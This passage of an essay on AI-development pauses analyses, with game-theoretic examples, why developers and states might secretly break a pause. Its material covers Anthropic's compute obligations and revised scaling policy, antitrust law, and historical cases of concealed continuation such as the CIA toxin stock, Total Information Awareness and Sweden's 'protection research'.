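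Very little of this is a sunk cost yet. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But unavoidable future bills affect a company's choices in the same way as money already spent.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, rents chips for 10 a month and expects training on them to be worth 12. A pause costs it 2 a month if it can cancel the lease, but 12 if it cannot, because it must still pay the rent. Similarly, in Gan's example, the temptation is just as strong if the country has not yet paid the 0.5 when the pause begins but will owe it either way.

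Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month. In the first half of 2026, at least 66 percent of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the same share of the coming payments went on capacity that sat idle during a six-month pause, Anthropic would pay about $23 billion for it. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because much internal use could continue during a pause, Anthropic can cancel some contracts, and some payments may be for equipment that has not yet arrived.

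Chips also lose value while they sit idle. A chip with a useful life of five years loses a tenth of that life in a six-month pause, and newer chips may make it less competitive by the time work resumes.

Debt adds to the pressure if a pause reduces revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's fixed compute bills with customers who can leave at any time. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, gives the interest rate as 9 percent, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

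Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a website repeating CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would save about $3.75 billion. But it expects compute to remain scarce, so it might not get the capacity back after the pause. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's overall commitments is subject to conditions or termination rights, about a quarter of the total disclosed a week before the November amendment.

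Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite The Information's estimate and argue that this capital "bets on speed" and will not let companies slow down. The contracts alone do not support so strong a claim, because Google is owed the same amount whether its chips train a new model or answer customers' questions. Shareholders have more reason than Google to object to a slowdown. At the top of the price range in the November filing, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion, which is hard to justify unless investors expect rapid growth.

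### Researchers who might leave

Researchers may leave a company during a pause. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who build frontier models would be the hardest hit by a pause and the most damaging to lose. They have high status and long-standing connections within the company, so they could rally colleagues against the decision. They also know methods that would speed up a rival's work. If only one company pauses, it may lose its lead both because its own work has stopped and because its staff move to competitors.

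The risk that researchers will leave gives a company a reason not to pause, or to let the forbidden work continue so that they stay. A pause that covers all the leading companies weakens this motive because researchers then have fewer places to go.

The way employees are paid can make the problem worse. One reader of the post noted that employees who own a share of future profits lose heavily when their company stops advancing, and recommended paying them mainly in money that would keep its value. The post's own proposals include early warning of a possible pause, paid leave and a plan that gives everyone something else to do. Another reader suggested assigning each employee a "pause role" in advance, such as a place on a safety project.

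People who replied disagreed about how hard such a switch would be. One thought that large companies seldom redirect many employees within weeks. Another answered that software companies reorganise all the time. Only a fairly small number of researchers would need new projects, this person said, because people who maintain servers or clean data could carry on much as before. A third argued that paying scarce experts not to work would help only until rivals had trained others, or until AI could replace them.

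The post and its replies offer arguments but no data on how many people would leave. Whether researchers would accept safety work probably depends on why they think the pause is happening. Those who share the company's fears have a reason to stay, but those who think the danger is exaggerated may feel they are wasting a year of their careers.

### Putting paused compute to other uses

A company that pauses can use its chips to serve customers or move them to safety research instead of leaving them idle, and either use makes stopping cheaper. If Larkfield can earn 9 a month by serving customers on the chips it cannot return, its pause costs 3 a month instead of 12.

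Anthropic appears well placed to redirect compute freed by a pause, which could go, at least at first, to customers it is currently turning away or limiting. It describes its compute as a single pool shared by all its work, and Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that customer demand exceeds the compute available. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue.

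After that, it might have to cut prices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output is just above one, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by slightly more than 1 percent. If a company divided its compute as Anthropic does and moved all its training, research and internal compute to serving customers, it would have about 3.4 times as much to sell. With an elasticity of 1.1, it would have to cut its price by about two thirds to sell it all, and revenue would rise by only 12 percent. With an elasticity of 2, revenue would rise by 86 percent.

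Gan notes that responses to price may be larger in the longer run. A company pausing alone could also win customers from its rivals, so its sales would respond more strongly to a price cut. If every developer paused and offered its spare compute at once, they would push prices down. A pause by all developers therefore makes it easier to keep staff but harder to earn money from idle chips.

The hardware may also be poorly suited to its new use. Anthropic warned investors that its leased or dedicated infrastructure could turn out not to meet its needs, and Gan suggests compute built for training could be an example. Passing equipment on to someone else may be harder still. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that the specialised chips Broadcom makes for Google are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer users can run their software on them.

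Developers can use freed compute for safety research without finding buyers for it, but the research brings in no comparable revenue and might also improve the models. Each extra chip also helps less. In Gan's scenario, 11 times the safety compute yields only about 2.2 times the learning. Gan tests fixed rules for dividing compute under 13 assumptions about how safety research works, and they do nearly as well as an informed choice unless safety research also advances capability.

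In the two-country example, a pause is worth more if the equipment has other uses. If each country has paid 0.5 in advance and recovers 0.3 by putting the equipment to other uses, the pause is worth 2.8, and the required chance of detection falls from 55 to 41 percent. If each recovers the full 0.5, the pause is worth 3.0 and the required chance returns to 32 percent. At Gan's original price for monitoring, the pause can begin only if each country recovers at least about 0.26.

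But the chips, the staff and the income that pays for them remain. A developer that serves customers from its training cluster can return the cluster to training when the pause ends, or earlier. Breakout in the example is still worth 3.7, because the country has kept everything it bought. If the price of inference collapsed during the pause and the country recovered only 0.1, the detection threshold would return to 50 percent, even though neither side had built or bought anything new.

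Giving up the equipment would remove more of the temptation. A country that had to buy it again would face the full development cost of 0.8, and its payoff from breakout would return to 3.2. But the country would also lose income from the equipment's other uses and respond more slowly if its rival cheated. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep their chips and researchers, whether or not they intend to honour the pause.

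## Why a promise to stop is hard to make binding, and why breach is hidden

A developer that keeps its chips and researchers during a pause can still break it, so its rivals have to rely partly on its promise. But much of the developer's reason for promising to stop was to get its rivals to stop, and that reason is gone once they have.

### Best to promise, best to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same weakness in economic policy. Even a government that understands the economy and wants what is best for society can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule.

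One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once houses are built, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the dams.

Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. The announcement was useful because it could influence what people did beforehand. Once they have acted, the government can no longer influence those actions, so it has no reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to follow through. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even if the government considers the whole future.

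Their main example is inflation. Unemployment in their model is

u = u* + λ(e − x),

where u* is its normal rate, e is the inflation people expect, x is actual inflation and λ is a positive constant. Suppose u* is 5 percent, λ is 0.5 and the government has promised zero inflation. If people believe the promise, the government can cut unemployment to 3 percent by letting inflation rise to 4 percent. If they foresee this, they expect 4 percent inflation from the start, and the country gets the inflation with unemployment still at 5 percent.

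A promise to pause can fail in the same way. The promise is useful for getting the rival to stop. But once the rival has stopped, a country in Gan's two-country example gets 3.2 by cheating undetected and 2.5 by keeping its word. A rival that foresees this never stops, and both countries end up in an open race worth 1.0 to each. Both would be better off if they could give up the freedom to cheat.

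The economist Thomas Schelling made this sort of self-restraint central to the theory of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls realising as a student that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy cannot hope to frighten it away.

To make its promise binding, a party to a pause has to make itself unable to advance. This is harder than burning a bridge to rule out retreat, because anyone can see that a bridge has been burnt. A developer would have to give up its chips and show that it had kept none, and even then its researchers would know how to build the next model.

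### States with no enforcer above them

Companies can take a broken contract to court, but states have no authority above them that can force them to keep a promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers is that a state cannot make a binding promise not to use power it expects to gain later. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining can break down when a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

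Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a territory worth 10 a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 1, and the winner keeps the territory for the rest of that time. The declining state has a 90 percent chance of winning this year but only a 10 percent chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. If it waits, it gets at most 12, with 10 this year and 2 next year, because the rising state could expect 8 from a war next year and would not accept less.

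The rising state would gladly promise to hand over 7 next year, because keeping 3 is better than the 1 it can expect from a war now. But next year it will have no reason to give more than 2. The declining state knows this, so it attacks now.

Gan notes, in contrast to Powell, that power can shift during a pause while the visible gap between the two sides stays the same, because compute keeps growing. The leader may therefore trust its rival's promise less in the second year than in the first, even if the rival has kept every term. That gives the leader a reason to end the pause while it is still safely ahead, or to start work in secret as insurance.

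### The price of being seen to break a promise

Voters, customers and allies can supply some of the enforcement missing between states by imposing audience costs, which are the political or reputational penalties for being seen to break a public promise. Fearon used the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) to explain why public threats can be believable. A leader who threatens force and then backs down loses standing at home, so a leader who doesn't intend to follow through has a reason not to make the threat.

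Michael Tomz tested whether voters react like this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He gave more than 1,000 American adults a story in which one country invades another. Some read that the US president stayed out from the beginning. Others read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. About half of the second group disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with about a third of the first, a gap of 16 percentage points. The invader succeeded in both versions, so the difference came from the empty threat.

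Tomz's experiment concerned threats to fight, and voters might care less about a promise to stop developing a technology. He also told respondents that the president had backed down, but voters can't punish a secret breach until somebody reveals it.

Suppose, in Gan's example, that a country breaking the pause in secret has a 20 percent chance of being found out in time. Hidden breach is then worth 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.76 on average, more than the 2.5 from compliance. The country incurs an audience cost whenever it withdraws openly, but only one time in five if it cheats in secret.

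| Audience cost | Keep the pause | Withdraw openly | Breach in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 2.36 |

An audience cost of 1 wipes out the whole value of open withdrawal, which did not tempt the country anyway, and still leaves secret breach better than compliance. The cost has to reach 1.3 to deter it. In general, if the chance of timely detection is p, the audience cost must be at least

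0.7/p − 2.2.

At a 10 percent chance of detection, this is 4.8, which is more than the country could gain from any outcome in the example. At 30 percent, it is 0.13. Public opinion can therefore make up for a small gap in monitoring but not a large one.

### How a penalty can drive a breach into hiding

An audience cost can also make matters worse if a party comes to regret its promise. Suppose that a country now values the pause at only 0.7, perhaps because its economy has suffered, and that working in secret reduces its payoff by an extra 1.9. Secret breach is then worth 0.86 with a 20 percent chance of detection. Open withdrawal is worth 1.0, so without an audience cost the country withdraws openly.

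With an audience cost of 0.5, open withdrawal is worth 0.5 to the country and secret breach is worth 0.76, so it does best to stay in the agreement and cheat. It does best to keep the pause only when the audience cost exceeds 0.8. Between about 0.18 and 0.8, the audience cost leads a country that would otherwise have withdrawn openly to continue in secret.

Treaty drafters can reduce this danger by making it acceptable to leave openly. If the country could give notice without penalty, but would still lose 0.5 if caught cheating, it would leave openly. The pause would end, but its rivals would know that it had ended. In the main example, such a clause would not tempt anyone to leave.

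### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

Companies can also revise a promise in public. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safety work fell behind.

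Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a new model turned out, during training, to be as capable as one that already needed stronger protection against theft, and that protection was not yet in place. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

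Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay work on a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". It will also delay if all its competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument and it can't yet match their safety. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition holds, and expects that it will often not have enough information to be sure.

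In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests had not shown clearly whether models had passed the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Second, government attention had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The policy document adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

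Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, notes that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not later drop. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was such a commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises.

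Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the pledge had raised the reputational stakes. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments. But they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The new policy also requires regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

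Anthropic made this revision openly, so it was not concealed continuation. The company published the new terms and its reasons, and made the change before reaching the higher levels that worried it. The revision only partly resembles time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, whereas Anthropic says that events did not go as it had hoped. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, because a company that merely found its promise inconvenient could also point to changed circumstances.

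Anthropic's old pledge was a weak commitment because the company could amend it without competitors' agreement. Under both versions of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

Williams and Freund note that the pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They do not claim that Anthropic withheld a finding. But when the tests are ambiguous, a company in this position can carry on without lying by concluding that the evidence is not yet strong enough.

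### What statutes, evaluators and deposits could change

A statute takes the decision to resume away from the developer. It can also add a fine, which works like an audience cost. If a company faces the same illustrative payoffs and a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be worth 1.3 to deter a breach. Unlike a rival, however, a regulator can still punish a breach that it discovers too late to stop. If every breach eventually came to light, a fine of 0.26 would be enough.

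That assumes the company can still pay and the government can still make it do so, which is doubtful if the secret work has brought the company decisive power. A legislature that passed the law partly to persuade foreign rivals to stop may also be tempted to grant exemptions once they have, like the government in the flood-plain example. If the rivals never stop, a developer bound by its own country's law gets 0.6, the worst payoff in Gan's example.

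Outside evaluators make detection more likely. If they raised the chance of detection from 20 to 32 percent, the company would have no reason to cheat, even without a fine. In September 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These commitments are also only promises. Evaluators might still miss work done elsewhere, and a company that chooses its evaluators may choose lenient ones. Anthropic has reduced the risk of lenient reviews of its risk reports by giving the Trust power to approve the reviewers.

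Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can inspect a project and warn about it but cannot stop it. They propose contracts that would give an outsider that power. This could halt a dangerous project, but it would not necessarily deter one. If the evaluator stops the forbidden work and the pause continues as before, a company that is caught still gets a payoff of up to 2.5, instead of the 1.0 it would get from an open race. With a 20 percent chance of detection, cheating is then worth up to 3.06, and deterring it would take a penalty of up to 2.8. The penalty needed is larger than it would be if companies expected cheating to restart the race.

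Each party could pay that penalty in advance by leaving a deposit with a neutral holder, who would keep it if that party broke the pause, so nobody would have to collect a fine from an unwilling company. If the chance of detection is 20 percent and the rival still restarts after a discovery, the deposit has to be worth 1.3, which is more than the whole cost of development in the example (0.8).

False findings of breach increase the deposit required. If an honest company has a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing its deposit, the deposit has to rise to about 1.73, and the company loses almost 0.09 on average. If honest companies lose their deposits as often as cheats do, no deposit is large enough. States also face the problem of finding a holder that a newly dominant power could not force to return the money.

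### Joint agreements and antitrust law

All these devices work better if rivals accept them together. A party that binds only itself may wait while the others advance. Under a joint agreement, each party can stop on condition that the others do, which raises the likely result of stopping from 0.6 to 2.5. Such an agreement still needs monitoring and penalties.

In the United States, those same provisions may expose companies to prosecution or lawsuits. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

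Companies might not fare much better if a court did consider their reasons. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently because it could cause catastrophic harm to people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general even if federal officials chose not to act.

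The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead compares versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The terms that would make a pause effective, such as duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection, would also help prove that the competitors had made an agreement.

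In the example, a company would bear this legal cost for joining whether or not it later cheated, so the cost does not make cheating more attractive. Once the cost exceeds 1.5, however, the company does better to stay out and race. A smaller legal risk could still lead companies to keep their understanding vague and leave out verification, which would make it easier for any of them to carry on in secret.

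Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when safety agreements would be lawful. A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. He considers such a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

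## Who keeps the work going inside a government or company

When a law or treaty binds a company or state, its leaders still have to get their own people to stop. Gan's model treats each country as a single actor with one set of payoffs. In a real halt, leaders give the order, and the units that were doing the work carry it out and report whether they have stopped.

A board or parliament that orders a pause relies on a research unit to carry it out, but the unit has different interests and knows things the board or parliament does not. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The unit has a budget to defend, and its members' careers may depend on the work. They may also believe the halt is a mistake. Some will leave, but others may stay and continue the work.

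A penalty that deters a company may not deter the people who do the work. Suppose the head of a training team at Larkfield, the fictional developer, would lose most of her staff and budget in a pause. If she secretly continues, she gains 3 by keeping them if her superiors don't catch her, and loses 7 if they do. By Avenhaus's rule for inspections, she complies only if she thinks the chance of being caught is above 30 percent. A fine on Larkfield does not change this threshold unless Larkfield makes her pay for it. If her breach would cause a rival to restart, the whole company would bear that loss, and her share might be small.

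Forbidden work can continue because a unit knowingly disobeys the order. It can also continue because people relabel it as something the order permits, either dishonestly or because they believe the description. Leaders can help it continue by deliberately avoiding finding out about it.

An executive can be better off not knowing about secret work. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive gains 2 from secret work if outsiders never discover it. If they do, she loses 10 if she knew about it and 3 if she did not. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the work is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 to her if she knows about it, so she would stop it. If she does not know, it is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so she does better not to ask. She would have a reason to ask only if the penalty for not knowing were above about 4.7.

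### The toxin in the CIA storeroom

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. Five years later, CIA officers found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom. A CIA official estimated that the shellfish toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. These details come from the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the published hearings of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies.

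Since 1952 the CIA had worked with the Army at Fort Detrick in Maryland to develop and store poisons. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project. In February 1970 Nathan Gordon, who ran the agency's chemistry branch, drafted a memorandum that included the option of moving the CIA's stock to a private laboratory. His superior, Sidney Gottlieb, declined to send it on and ended the project instead.

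In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, Gordon recalled telling the Army to do as it saw fit with the CIA's stock. Some days later, an Army project officer called to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon consulted his own project officer and a technical adviser, accepted the offer and told none of his superiors. The delivery also contained more than 5 grams that had apparently belonged to the Army.

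Gordon argued that the toxin was a chemical, not a biological agent, so the policy did not cover it. The White House announcement of 14 February 1970 did describe toxins as chemical substances, as he pointed out, but it also ordered their destruction. A secret presidential decision six days later also covered toxins made by chemical synthesis, though Gordon never saw it. He testified that no order to search for and destroy the agency's stocks had reached him, and that he would have been a "darned fool" not to search the storeroom if one had.

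William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, told the Church Committee that the former branch chief had given investigators a different reason for keeping the toxin. The chief had said it was so hard to isolate that destroying it made no sense, especially as the agency would have no future source. The difficulty of replacing something can be a good reason to keep it, unlike the effort already spent on it, but not when the president has ordered its destruction.

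The witnesses also disagreed about the order of events. In Colby's account, the branch chief already had the toxin when his superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, and he passed on the instruction without mentioning the toxin. Gordon said the Army made its offer after he had given Fort Detrick the instruction. Colby's version looks more like deliberate disobedience, while Gordon's leaves more room for an honest, if convenient, misreading of the policy.

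Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and Thomas Karamessines, his deputy for covert operations, agreed that the agency had to comply. According to the Church Committee's *Testimony of Ambassador Richard Helms* (1975), Karamessines told Gottlieb to end the programme and return any materials the agency held, and Gottlieb reported that he had done so. Neither Helms nor Karamessines issued a written order. Helms did not order a search of the CIA's own buildings, because he thought all the toxins were at Fort Detrick and trusted colleagues he had known for years.

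This testimony does not show that Helms or Karamessines suspected the truth, so it is better evidence of careless supervision than of deliberate ignorance. Gordon's branch had kept a forbidden stock but had not continued a weapons programme, and the CIA did no research on the toxin during those five years. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that Helms called the episode "an aberration". It also reported that the storeroom held other poisons the agency considered exempt because they were not meant as general weapons of war.

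The secret came out because a later director, Colby, had repeatedly told his staff to report past activities that might now look questionable. In April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the work at Fort Detrick, and the search that followed uncovered the toxin in May.

### Total Information Awareness under other names

Gordon relied on his own reading of an order, but with Total Information Awareness, Congress itself wrote an exception into the ban. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. John Poindexter, who directed the programme, wanted to predict terrorist attacks by searching for patterns in travel, financial, medical and other records. Many people feared it would put innocent Americans under surveillance.

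In September 2003 Congress cut off the programme's money. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (Congressional Record, 2003) barred funds for the programme, its DARPA components and any successor elsewhere in the federal government, and it closed Poindexter's office. But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which were described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

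National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) identified two of the largest parts of the programme that survived. Both moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The prototype that tied the programme's tools together was renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, which built software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". Much of the work stayed with the same contractors, and official descriptions of the projects hardly changed. An executive at one contractor told subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them continue much of their previous work. A colleague reminded staff to call the old programme terminated.

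The magazine's conclusion that the government had stopped the programme "in name only" may overstate the breach. If the classified annex covered Basketball and Topsail, the agencies were doing what Congress had allowed, and this was not concealed continuation in the strict sense. If the annex did not cover them, the ban on successors probably applied. Nobody can settle this without reading the annex. The evidence that the government hid the work from the public is much stronger than the evidence that it broke the law.

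The secrecy also kept many legislators from knowing what they had voted for. In February 2006 Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close the programme, asked intelligence chiefs whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI both said they did not know, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, offered to answer in closed session. Shane Harris, who reported the story for National Journal, presumed that the answer was yes.

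Outsiders had known part of the story since 2003. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported the closure the week it happened and named a surviving programme in its headline. Within months, people with direct knowledge of the contracts told the Associated Press that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. In that story, published by CBS News as *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called Congress's action "a shell game". Harris later used leaked documents to add the projects' names, dates and new home.

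The prototype had included technology to protect privacy, but National Journal reported that this may have been dropped or scaled back after the move. Basketball had funding at least until September 2004. By early 2006 Topsail was losing its funding too, so the transfer did not keep the work going indefinitely.

### Swedish bomb research as protection

In Sweden, the government itself introduced the label that let the work continue. The country's defence research institute, FOA, had studied nuclear weapons since 1945, mainly to learn how to protect against them but also how to build them. Until 1954 only a small group of politicians, officers and researchers knew about the second aim. The public argument that followed split the governing Social Democrats.

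By 1958 FOA had drawn up one programme for designing a nuclear weapon and another for research on protection. That July, parliament approved only the protection research and, for the time being, ruled out research aimed directly at producing nuclear weapons. This let the government put off deciding whether to build a bomb without giving up the option.

Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, concluded from declassified FOA documents that the institute exceeded the limit at least twice. He thinks the government adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism, while FOA did the construction research needed to estimate what a bomb would require and cost. Anders Fröman, who had worked at FOA and read the study before publication, disagreed with this part of the analysis.

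The dispute is hard to settle because the limit was vague and later changed. The government had told parliament that nobody could draw a clear line between protection and construction research while Sweden kept its options open. The protection programme included much of the weapons programme's work, at about three quarters of the cost. FOA and several politicians still found it too narrow. In 1960 parliament agreed to widen it and let the government set the limits, so work that the original limit prohibited could have been permitted from then on.

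The prime minister, Tage Erlander, knew that the label covered more than shelters and medicine. In 1959 he confirmed to the head of the armed forces that the research would produce results on warhead design. If Jonter is right, FOA did roughly what the government wanted, and the government was the agent that misled its principal, the parliament.

Sweden gave up its plans when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Jonter (2010) writes in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that Sweden could by then have produced weapons within a few years. The press debated for decades what FOA, the defence research institute, had done under the label "protection research", and the government held an inquiry. Much of the evidence became public only in the 1990s, when officials declassified FOA's records. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate then paid for Jonter's 2001 study to show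 international inspectors that the work had ended.

FOA lacked the plutonium for a bomb, and neither of its two programmes included the plants needed to make it. The government could describe laboratory work as protection, but a military reactor would have been much harder to describe that way.

### Exemptions in an AI pause

A pause in frontier AI would probably need exemptions too. The claims about AI that follow are inferred from these cases, which do not show that any AI developer has abused an exemption.

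Governments often exclude national security from rules on technology. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a pause had a similar exclusion, a company could stop a project and a classified programme could lawfully take it over, perhaps with the same staff. The government would be complying with the pause while the public believed that the work had ended. The legality of the work would do little to reassure a rival state. If it expected such transfers, it might restart its own programme even if none had taken place.

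An exemption for defensive work poses another problem, because a model that finds security holes for engineers to repair can also help an attacker. Nixon's order exempted toxins needed for defensive research, but Colby readily conceded that the CIA had kept more than that research required. Investigators could therefore consider the amount the agency kept as well as its intentions. A limit on compute for defensive AI work might similarly give investigators an amount to check.

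Safety research most resembles the Swedish case, because it is hard to separate from capability work and a safety team may have good reasons to want a stronger model to study. When a pause halts capability research, the people who were doing it have the strongest motive to describe their next project as safety research, and many may believe the description. Their managers, much like the Swedish government, have little reason to question it if the results would be useful after the pause.

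A large AI training run, like a plutonium reactor, would be hard to disguise as something else. But many algorithmic advances need only a few chips, so experiments labelled as other work could take an AI programme further than laboratory work alone took Sweden's nuclear weapons programme.

An exemption is safer if the unit that benefits from it does not decide what it covers. Gordon's branch decided for itself that a toxin was a chemical. An official outside the branch who read the order would have found that interpretation hard to accept.

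### How many people can keep a secret

The more people know about forbidden work, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how much more likely. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

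The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 245 in a million per year.

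Suppose 1,000 people at Larkfield know that it is training a forbidden model. The chance of exposure within three years is about 1 percent at the lowest rate and about 48 percent at the highest.

In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of detection within 12 months deters a breakout. For leaks alone to create that chance, about 2,000 people would have to know the secret at the highest of these rates, and about 118,000 at the lowest. By Scher's rough estimate, fewer than 118,000 people in the world can advance frontier AI.

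The estimates of p are weak. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which makes exposure look more likely than it is. But for PRISM he counted about 30,000 people, roughly the whole staff of the NSA, and most of them probably knew nothing about it. Including them makes the people who did know look less likely to talk than they were. The formula also treats people as acting independently, although colleagues may encourage one another to speak or to keep quiet.

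The formula also has mathematical flaws. It never gives more than a 63 percent chance that a secret will come out within a year, however many people know it. As people who know the secret die, the calculated chance that it has already come out can fall, which is impossible.

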